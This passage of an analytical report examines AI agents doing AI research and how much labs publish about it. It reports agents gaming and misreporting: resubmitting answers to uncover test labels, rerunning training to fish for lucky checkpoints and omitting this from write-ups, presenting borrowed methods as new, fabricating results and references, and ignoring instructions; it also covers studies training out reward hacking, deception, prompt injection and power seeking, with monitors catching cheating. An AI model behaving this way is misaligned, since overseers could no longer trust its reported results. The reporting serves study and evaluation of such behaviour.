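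Some of the methods they found are simple. One trains the student first on the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68. Another, which scored 0.78, treats each label as an unreliable report and combines it with the student's own opinion using Bayes' rule:

P(answer | label) ∝ P(label | answer) × P(answer).

Suppose the student gives answer A a 70 percent chance of being better, but the teacher labels B as better, and the teacher's labels are right 60 percent of the time on similar examples. The weight for A is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the weight for B is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so A still has a 61 percent chance of being better. The student trains on these revised labels, the method uses the improved student to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and the cycle repeats once more.

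A third method scored 0.93. It relies partly on the fact that a sound judge should prefer the same answer regardless of the order in which the two appear. Without using any labels, the method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and favours those that make the student both confident and consistent across the two orders.

### What the score of 0.97 is worth

The comparison with human researchers is uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test questions. Wen and colleagues admit that the test set had in effect become a tuning set.

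Some agents went further and gamed the score. Some changed their answers to the five test questions they were least sure of, one at a time, and resubmitted to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. Others trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. On a coding task, agents ran the candidate programs against tests of their own, which bypassed both the teacher and the student. Wen and colleagues predicted none of this. They found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten.

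Transfer to new tasks is therefore better evidence than the score. Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods, changing only the settings, on separate tasks in which a model judges whether solutions to maths and coding problems are correct. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on maths but failed on code, probably because it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

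The researchers also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they elicited the model's preferences poorly, because they asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B. They may be right, but until someone tries a better way of asking, the evidence is that a method discovered on small models did not help a large one.

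Anthropic released the sandbox, the datasets and the code for the small-model experiments, which makes that part of the post a full publication. It gives less detail once the work moves to a model the company sells. The production test gets one paragraph, with few details of the data or settings, which is close to a summary disclosure.

Wen and colleagues also published what they learned about managing a team of agents. Agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than without one, because the sequence pushed them into full training runs before they had tested an idea with less compute. They also made better use of shared findings when each had a local copy to browse rather than a search tool. These lessons come from development runs that the team did not validate at full scale. Still, a lab that wanted to keep its methods secret would presumably not have published such practical knowledge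 about delegating research.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved from an abstract supervision problem to faults that deployed models show. For each of ten faults, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train the fault out of a small open-weight model.

A run starts with four other agents that survey the literature. Each of the five researchers then repeats a cycle:

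1. It reads the survey, the results so far and its own notes, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper on the method, which nobody can change once the results are in.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checks that the code matches the paper and breaks no rules. The agent may not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
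5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

A method is graded on each of three to five safety benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieves, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that fails to improve on even one benchmark gets zero overall. A method is disqualified if the trained model is clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

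| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Possible improvement achieved | Ideas from human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% | 5 |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false | 82% | 6 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 7 |
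| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% | 4 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% | none |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 1 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | none |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | none |
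| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 4 |

Chen and colleagues took more precautions against gaming than the April study. The agents never saw the test questions, and each failure had an additional benchmark that the agents did not know existed. The top method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all conversations with an automated auditor that tried to provoke the failure. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

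The agents' methods were mostly conventional. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. The agents' strength in this study was testing and combining known techniques quickly.

### Why the human comparison is not direct

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, at $150 an hour, and together they supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The team implemented every idea, ran training for each with three random seeds, and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

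Anthropic's researchers do not call this a direct comparison, because the people could not see their results and try again. The agents saw a score after every attempt and made roughly 150 attempts per failure. A second try might have helped the people a great deal. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. Some ideas made the model safer but failed that check, a kind of fault a researcher would normally fix on the next try.

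Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' lead, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If every method were equally good and the scores varied only through normally distributed noise, the best of 150 scores would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about one. The noise would have to be large to explain the whole lead.

The result looks less one-sided when attempts are counted. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They made 150 attempts in at most 48 hours, so at a steady pace they would have made about 20 by then. A person's single untested idea was therefore worth many of the agents' attempts, though those attempts were cheap, at roughly $4 an hour for each agent's model use.

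In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents benefit from human ideas. They started 30 runs from one human idea each and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This is stronger evidence than the head-to-head contest, because both groups could iterate. It still applies only to problems with ready-made benchmarks, which people had chosen. Chen and colleagues note that researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

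### A trial on Claude itself

The August paper also describes an experiment that a lab publishing selectively would be unlikely to publish. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could only create training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

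The 65 percent probably overstates the agent's performance. It is the best of more than 50 results, and the agent was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the figure. Anthropic's full training also had to address many problems outside the ten in the audit. Even so, a lab in this case described how one of its models helped train a stronger one, and reported the time taken, the amount of data, the number of attempts and a comparison with the released product.

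The study's code and benchmarks are public, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on small models. They cannot repeat the Opus experiment because they have no access to the early version of the model. The disclosure of the Opus experiment falls between full publication and a summary, but is much closer to full publication than the April study's paragraph on Sonnet 4.

### AlphaEvolve and AIRA2

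Both Anthropic studies are safety research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves algorithms and code, including code used to train Google's models. Alexander Novikov and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper of the same name, and Kirgis and colleagues group it with other research on verifiable tasks.

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. At each step it picks some earlier programs from the database, shows them to a language model and asks for an edit. It then runs and scores the edited program, and adds it to the database if it is promising. This is an evolutionary search in which the language model provides the mutations and the scoring function provides the selection. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, the database keeps more than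 the current best program.

According to the paper, Google used the system on its own infrastructure, where the system found a job-scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also sped up a piece of code that Google uses to train its Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. A 23 percent speedup reduces the time spent running that code by about 19 percent, so a total saving of 1 percent implies that the code accounted for only about 5 percent of training time.

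AlphaEvolve itself ran on Gemini models, so Google had published a small example of AI speeding up the training of later AI more than a year before the usage reports of autumn 2026. This is capability research on a production system, which is evidence that labs do not simply publish safety work and withhold capability work. The paper explains the search in enough detail for others to build something similar, and Google released material for checking the mathematical results. But it did not release the system's code with the paper, and outsiders cannot verify the savings in data centres and in Gemini training.

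Meta's AIRA2 is even closer to automated AI research, because the items in its population are experiments. Akhbari describes it as an evolutionary search that selects among candidate experiments and builds up a lineage of scored solutions across runs. In the learning-rate example, it might keep several schedules, including one that is not yet the best, and derive new experiments from them.

Meta published enough about AIRA2 for Akhbari, who works at Amazon, to analyse how it searches and compare its design with other research agents in some detail. This does not show whether Meta uses AIRA2 to develop its own main models. As with AlphaEvolve, a lab can publish a method for capability research and say much less about what the method does in production.

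### GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller model

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and said at the launch that Sol had autonomously post-trained Luna, the smallest of the three models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex. Sol's task was to find suitable training settings, choose the GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running. An OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. OpenAI showed the prompt with parts blacked out.

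Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, soon gave a more modest account. Most of the settings already existed because OpenAI had used them for Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted them to a smaller model and ran the job. Liu still called this "a huge deal", because it would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

The two accounts describe different amounts of delegation. The launch presentation could easily give the impression that Sol had designed a post-training recipe, which involves choosing the data, the methods and the standard of success. Adapting an existing recipe is mostly building and running. Four researcher-weeks is a substantial saving, but it is one employee's estimate, and outsiders have nothing to compare it with.

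Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention Sol's part in Luna's post-training. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), doesn't mention it either. It does report how much internal use has grown, and it gives scores on a self-improvement index of 57.9 for Sol and 41.7 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does report a good deal about Sol's test performance. One test is a shorter version of PostTrainBench, with five hours per run and 12 combinations of model and target. A score of 0 means no improvement on the base model, and 100 means matching the developer's own post-trained version. Sol averaged 50.3 and GPT-5.5 averaged 38.8. OpenAI concluded that its new models still could not reliably design and carry out full post-training recipes across different models and goals. This conclusion fits Liu's account better than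 it fits the launch presentation.

In another test, agents tried to shorten the training time of a small language model. Sol cut it by about 10 percent, while the best human solution cuts it by 72 percent. On a set of 41 real bugs and six related auditing tasks from OpenAI's own research, Sol solved 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for GPT-5.5. The card explains how these tests work and gives the scores, but the bugs come from private research code, so outsiders cannot rerun the debugging test.

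The system card thus gives outsiders quite detailed evidence of Sol's abilities but doesn't describe a specific occasion when OpenAI relied on them. A full publication of the Luna project would include the complete prompt, the settings Sol started from and the changes it made, the number of failed runs, every time a person stepped in, and a comparison with a version of Luna that people had post-trained. OpenAI probably has all of this in its logs except the comparison.

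### Small experiments and production models

The view that labs publish selectively gets a lot right, but subject matter alone doesn't predict how much a lab will release. AlphaEvolve and AIRA2 are published capability research, while labs release only a summary of their work on some bounded problems. For example, Anthropic's post on its internal use of Claude gives only average speed-ups for its training-code test, in which a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

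A project's distance from production models is a better predictor of how much a lab publishes than its subject is. Labs tend to release methods, and often code, for experiments on small or open models. When the work involves their own main models, they usually release only a paragraph, a percentage or a demonstration. Wen and colleagues' study and the AlphaEvolve paper both shift from the first kind of disclosure to the second partway through. The Opus experiment is the clearest exception, and it concerned safety, so subject may still make some difference.

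Published work also can't show what share of their safety research the labs publish, because outsiders can't count the unpublished projects. Even if most of the labs' fullest publications on research agents concern safety or benchmarks, the labs could still be keeping most of their safety research private. Suppose a lab runs 100 safety projects and 400 capability projects with agents, and publishes 20 of the safety projects and five of the capability projects. Safety would account for 20 of its 25 publications, even though 80 of its safety projects remained private.

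The table covers the main examples, including the benchmarks and usage figures described earlier.

| Lab | Subject | Form of publication | Code or data released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agents that study weak-to-strong supervision | Research post | Code, datasets and baselines; not the production test |
| Anthropic | Agents that reduce ten alignment failures | Paper | Code and benchmarks; not the early Opus model |
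| Anthropic | Claude's share of its own code and research | Company posts | Totals only |
| OpenAI | MLE-bench | Paper | Code and tasks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 models' ability to do AI research | System card | Scores; some tests adapt public benchmarks |
| OpenAI | Sol's post-training of Luna | Launch presentation and an employee's comment | None, apart from a partly blacked-out prompt |
| OpenAI | Researchers' use of agents | Company reports | Totals only |
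| Google DeepMind | AlphaEvolve | Paper | Mathematical results; not the system's code |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes delegated to agents | Safety report | Totals only |
| Meta | AIRA2 | Paper | Unconfirmed |
| Meta | AIRS-Bench | Paper, with university researchers | Tasks and scoring code |

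## Whether agents available to outsiders can do open-ended AI research

Any university group can rent a strong model and run it in a free scaffold. This lets outsiders automate AI research, and not just the programming it involves, only if the agents can take an open question and return a sound answer without a score to optimize. If they can, frontier labs have no monopoly on automated AI research, whatever else they keep private. Otherwise, outsiders still need researchers to direct the agents.

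The AI Scientist's workshop paper is weak evidence on whether agents available to outsiders can do open-ended AI research, because people chose it from many outputs and the workshop accepted most submissions. Four later studies tested this more directly.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues designed their shadow evaluations to test agents without a fixed score and without conference reviewers, who have little time for each paper and often disagree. They took the main research question from each of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS 2026 and not yet public, so agents couldn't find the answers online. An agent worked on each question, and then a member of the original paper's team, who knew the question from months of work, graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

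One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how the "personas" of language models, meaning their personality-like traits, are structured and how far one can control them. The other, from a team at the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model can go wrong when new data differ from the data it learned from, for example when a hospital uses it on a different group of patients. The task was to design a detector for these shifts. The researchers call this paper TabPFN, after a model of this type.

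Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, separate credit for GPUs, a Linux machine and web access. Each could also start subagents, including a referee that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents had five days, and the team added a sixth when both drafts fell short of the agents' own standard. The team also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no hints about either question.

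| Grade from the original researchers | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

Both graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to what their own teams had tried early on. The agents did worse at deciding which hypotheses to keep. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore and planned to compare three methods, but after five hours it had tried one, seen some basic positive results and dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, using real tables with artificial shifts, and rejected them all. With more than 100 hours left, it stopped looking for a detector and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offer no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who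 graded it, called this "a huge leap", since the failure of a few signals doesn't show that no signal exists.

Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures from the logs: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to design flaws, an inability to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions. As an example of poor awareness of money, the runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Both papers also departed from instructions by exceeding the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

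The referee subagent did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although the experiments needed redesigning. One reason may be that the reviews listed the fatal flaws among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI referee could help train better research agents. But both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether this referee would recognise good work or reject everything.

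The agents did much better at the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduces every result in their papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except the bug in OpenClaw, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted before the runs that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

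### Rediscovering a training method

Researchers can also compare agents' work with a recent discovery, provided the model being tested has never seen it. Owen and Bye (2026) describe such a test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked agents to invent a post-training technique and compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had published earlier that year.

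In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths or coding problems uses little more than whether an attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses feedback that explains the failure, such as an error message. The same model reprocesses its attempt with the feedback added to its input, which makes some next words more likely and others less likely. Training then moves the model towards those revised probabilities, so that it chooses better even without feedback.

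Two agents, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one on Anthropic's Fable 5, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat. They had no internet access. Owen and Bye expressed each result as a share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. However, it made training much slower, so a comparison that ignores time overstates its benefit. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the share dropped to 15 percent. If the baseline scored 40 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would score 47 by the first measure and 43 by the second. Even the smaller gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had copied. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

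Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs in the hope of a lucky score. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also presented their methods as new in their write-ups, although their reasoning showed that they were building on existing work.

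Sol had shown similar behaviour before its release. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that Sol had in some cases cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR found so much cheating that it couldn't measure the model's time horizon. Its estimate was about 11 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

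While Epoch AI was preparing its results, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for the method's name, then got the best score of all with a partial copy of SDPO that it didn't credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. In a further test, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the published result. These runs show that even a known idea can be hard to implement well enough to get its full benefit, but they can't measure invention.

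InnovationEval has so far used only one target, SDPO, which is demanding because Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded. Many capable human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same brief would also have failed to find anything as good, but the study didn't include such a team. Its result shows that the agents fell far short of one successful human project, but it doesn't show that they fell short of typical researchers. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, by contrast, easily outscored researchers who had spent a week tuning older methods, which was an easier comparison than a strong baseline plus a successful new paper.

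### What reviewers miss without the code

In the Cornell study of 117 agent-written papers, Zhang and colleagues gave agents more freedom over the research question. Each agent received only a field of computer science, such as computer vision or operating systems, and chose its own topic. The scaffold, ResearchArena, provided short guidelines for proposing an idea, running experiments and writing the paper, but did not otherwise direct the agent. Three agents each made three attempts in each of 13 fields.

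Some of the papers looked as good as human work when judged by the text alone. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that scores manuscripts on the ICLR conference's ten-point scale, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45. Human submissions to ICLR averaged 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. The agents' papers cost about $9 each. Papers from FARS, Analemma's closed system, averaged 5.06 with the same tool and reportedly cost more than $1,000 each.

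Zhang and colleagues then had all three agents review every paper again with access to the code, data and logs, and two of the researchers checked each paper for mismatches.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and data | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
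| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the question | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Work that departs from its own plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Some of Kimi Code's papers reported comparisons with other methods that the agent had never run. The text-only reviewer also gave credit for plausible ideas that didn't work and for candid-sounding negative results. Zhang and colleagues judged from its reviews that it would have accepted 41 percent of Claude Code's papers, but they themselves concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

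Codex was the most honest agent but not the most ambitious. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per attempt, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often called its work a pilot study. Because it planned fewer experiments, it left fewer of them undone, but its evidence was also weaker. For a group choosing an agent, this fault is probably easier to fix than fabrication, because someone can repeat a small, honest experiment on a larger scale, while fabricated results are worthless.

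Other researchers have found the same kinds of misconduct in well-known public systems. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. Both systems fabricated results when experiments went wrong, and ran experiments several times but reported only the best outcome. Shah said discovering this took a lot of detective work.

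In the Cornell comparison, though, nobody inspected the code behind the human papers, and some of those papers would probably also have lost marks if someone had. The drop in the agents' scores therefore shows how misleading their manuscripts were, but not how far their work is from human work.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that computing power was not the bottleneck. They reran Codex on more powerful hardware in the eight fields that need GPUs, and its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. (The paper gives the hardware as one H100 in one place and eight in another.) The result supports only the narrow claim that faster chips alone did not make Codex design better experiments. Codex planned the fewest experiments of any agent, so it had the least use for extra computing power. Claude Code, which planned nearly twice as many, might have gained more. The test also doesn't apply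 to a team of people who already know which large experiment they want to run.

### Nearly a thousand agents and their journal

From 19 August to 12 November 2026, 936 agents in 35 laboratories published research on a shared server at alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), people supplied the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly on language models with no more than 14 billion parameters. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude. The laboratories reported any human involvement themselves, as the Vietnamese outlet Soha points out in *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, so the agents may have had more help than the laboratories reported.

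The organisers matched 202 of the agents' studies with recent human preprints, removed the author information and had two Google Gemini models rate the full texts. The iXBT article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of ten.

| Rated by language models | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
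| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

These ratings deserve little weight because the judges saw only the text, and the Cornell study showed that this can be badly misleading. The alphaXiv organisers also tested 21 text-only AI judges on papers with scrambled words, and every one failed this basic check. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored about the same as the human preprints.

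The journal that one laboratory's agents founded in the final week provides better evidence. Its text-only referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. They were therefore right about 17 of the 32 drafts, or 53 percent, which is barely better than chance.

Checks that ran the code did much better. One agent, acting as guest editor, turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into small programs and ran them on the data. These tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, and for 24 of the 120 they had called minor. In another case, an agent audited its own paper after a warning from the journal's editor and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the agent withdrew the paper.

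Yet when agents recomputed headline figures from the saved output files, every figure they tested was correct. But many of the conclusions did not follow from those figures. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent treated this as proof that there was no effect. The TabPFN agent had made much the same mistake. An experiment with few runs can easily miss a real effect, so a null result is weak evidence of no effect unless the experiment was large enough to detect one.

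The organisers also compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 human papers on the subject from leading conferences. About 90 percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a way of posing the problem, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. Maier adds that 76 percent of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the best existing method, compared with 11 percent for the agents. The comparison favours people because the conferences had already filtered out weaker human papers, while the agents' studies were not filtered. Such strict selection could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the unfiltered human preprints also scored slightly higher on novelty than the agents' studies.

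Times Higher Education quotes the organisers as saying that agents without human direction "clustered around small open-weight models and incremental benchmark variants". These are sensible choices for finishing a study at low cost, but less useful for finding an idea that would change how people train models.

### Small samples and graders with a stake

The studies differ in how much they left open and how many cases they covered.

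| Study | Who chose the question | How the researchers judged success | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | People | Grades from the original researchers | Two questions |
| InnovationEval | People | Score against one published method | One method |
| ResearchArena | Agents, within 13 fields | AI reviews and human inspection | 117 papers |
| alphaXiv | Agents, within topics set by people | AI ratings and checks that run the code | 936 studies |

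Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed, because agents that succeed fairly often could still fail twice. Before the results were in, the median forecast among collaborators on the shadow evaluations was a 30 percent chance of at least a weak accept. At that rate, both papers would fail 49 percent of the time (0.7²), assuming their outcomes were independent.

The 117 failures in ResearchArena set a tighter limit on the success rate. If each paper had a 3 percent chance of reaching the standard, the chance that none would is 0.97¹¹⁷, or about 3 percent. The papers are not fully independent, because three agents wrote them, working repeatedly in the same fields, but a high success rate is still hard to reconcile with this result. The shadow evaluations add detailed evidence about why the agents failed, which scores alone wouldn't provide.

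The graders in the shadow evaluations knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but that preference doesn't explain the complaints about artificial data and unsupported conclusions. The agent's own AI referee also raised many of the same points. One external tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, did recommend accepting early drafts, but by Zhang and colleagues' reading it would also have accepted 52 percent of the human papers that ICLR rejected.

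The core team behind the shadow evaluations had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely in the near future. They discuss this openly, have released most of their materials, and write in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like opponents to join future studies. The organisers of the alphaXiv experiment had a different stake, because they ran it on their own platform. They also found that people were better at producing new ideas, so that conclusion doesn't depend on one group's expectations.

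### Better scaffolds and newer models

Two thirds of the collaborators on the shadow evaluations thought a poor scaffold might explain a failed run. Their concern had some basis, because a bug in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the personas agent five times. Each restart erased part of the agent's working memory.

To test this explanation, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The new agent clearly improved on the first run by finding real data with a natural shift. But its experiments were also too small, its work contributed nothing new, and it ended with a negative result. It misjudged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The failures therefore didn't come from OpenClaw alone, although the team had put less work into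 the Codex version.

A better scaffold could still help. The first alphaXiv laboratory scored well because people had given its agents a good procedure for replication. A written procedure could also require larger experiments or force an agent to start again after repeated rejections. It's less clear that anyone can write instructions for recognising an interesting result. Kirgis and colleagues had told their agents to explore longer, but the agents acknowledged the rule and then ignored it. When the team asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes in response to single examples, much as the research agents had done with their hypotheses.

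A stronger reason for caution is that all four studies used models that companies have since replaced or soon will, and more capable agents may already do better. In the shadow evaluations, pilot runs without extended reasoning produced such poor papers that the team didn't ask the original researchers to grade them. Owen and Bye also think recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year ago would have.

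But some of the weaknesses have lasted through several generations of models. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an earlier test of four research ideas, three failed and one led to a paper at a 2025 conference for AI-written research. The failures included drifting from the plan, losing track of context, declaring success too early and lacking scientific taste. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models, including these two new ones, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its staff. This suggests that the newest models still need supervision in a research organisation, although the tasks didn't test open-ended research.

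Outsiders also can't always test a model at full strength. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their main experiments because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Epoch AI did use Fable 5, so the poor result in its test may partly reflect that limit. If labs restrict the research abilities of the models they sell, tests by outsiders will understate what the labs' own agents can do.

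### Engineering without judgement

Agents that anyone can rent now do most of the engineering in a small AI research project. They can set up the machines, run hundreds of experiments and recompute the results, often for very little money. The alphaXiv journal carried out 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in total. Agents are far less reliable at deciding whether an experiment is large enough, whether a failed idea deserves a better test, or what a null result means. All four studies found such weaknesses, despite their different designs.

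The two kinds of work partly overlap. An agent that reruns an experiment until it gets a lucky result has made a bad scientific decision, but a program could catch this by comparing the write-up with the log. Better checks may therefore catch many failures of honesty, and outsiders can build those checks themselves. It is harder to check whether an agent has chosen a worthwhile question, because it can correctly report every number in a study that nobody needs.

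An outside group can thus automate a good deal of its research if its members choose the questions, approve the designs and interpret the results. OpenAI describes its own use of agents in roughly the same way, and its agents still fail to finish more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The four studies don't rule out a much better research agent inside a lab. But a lab wouldn't need one to stay ahead, because it can put many experienced researchers in charge of the same kind of agents.

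## Why frontier developers may keep the work internal

Frontier labs publish less about their research than they once did. Developers have named two reasons, competition and safety, in their own documents. Outsiders infer most of the others: that the work depends on private code and unreleased models, that writing it up takes too much time, that research speed is hard to measure, and that public claims can create legal trouble. Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies, because a lab would stay quiet whether it was protecting a trade secret or withholding a dangerous method.

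### How publication narrowed

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. In March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and the safety implications of such models.

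In the same month, Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up capabilities progress. The policy is older than useful research agents, but a better way to automate AI research would count as capabilities work by almost any definition.

Google DeepMind had a stronger tradition of academic publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported that the company had added more review before publication and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. DeepMind still disclosed some work on automated research. A month later, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts, it announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves algorithms, including some used to train its own models.

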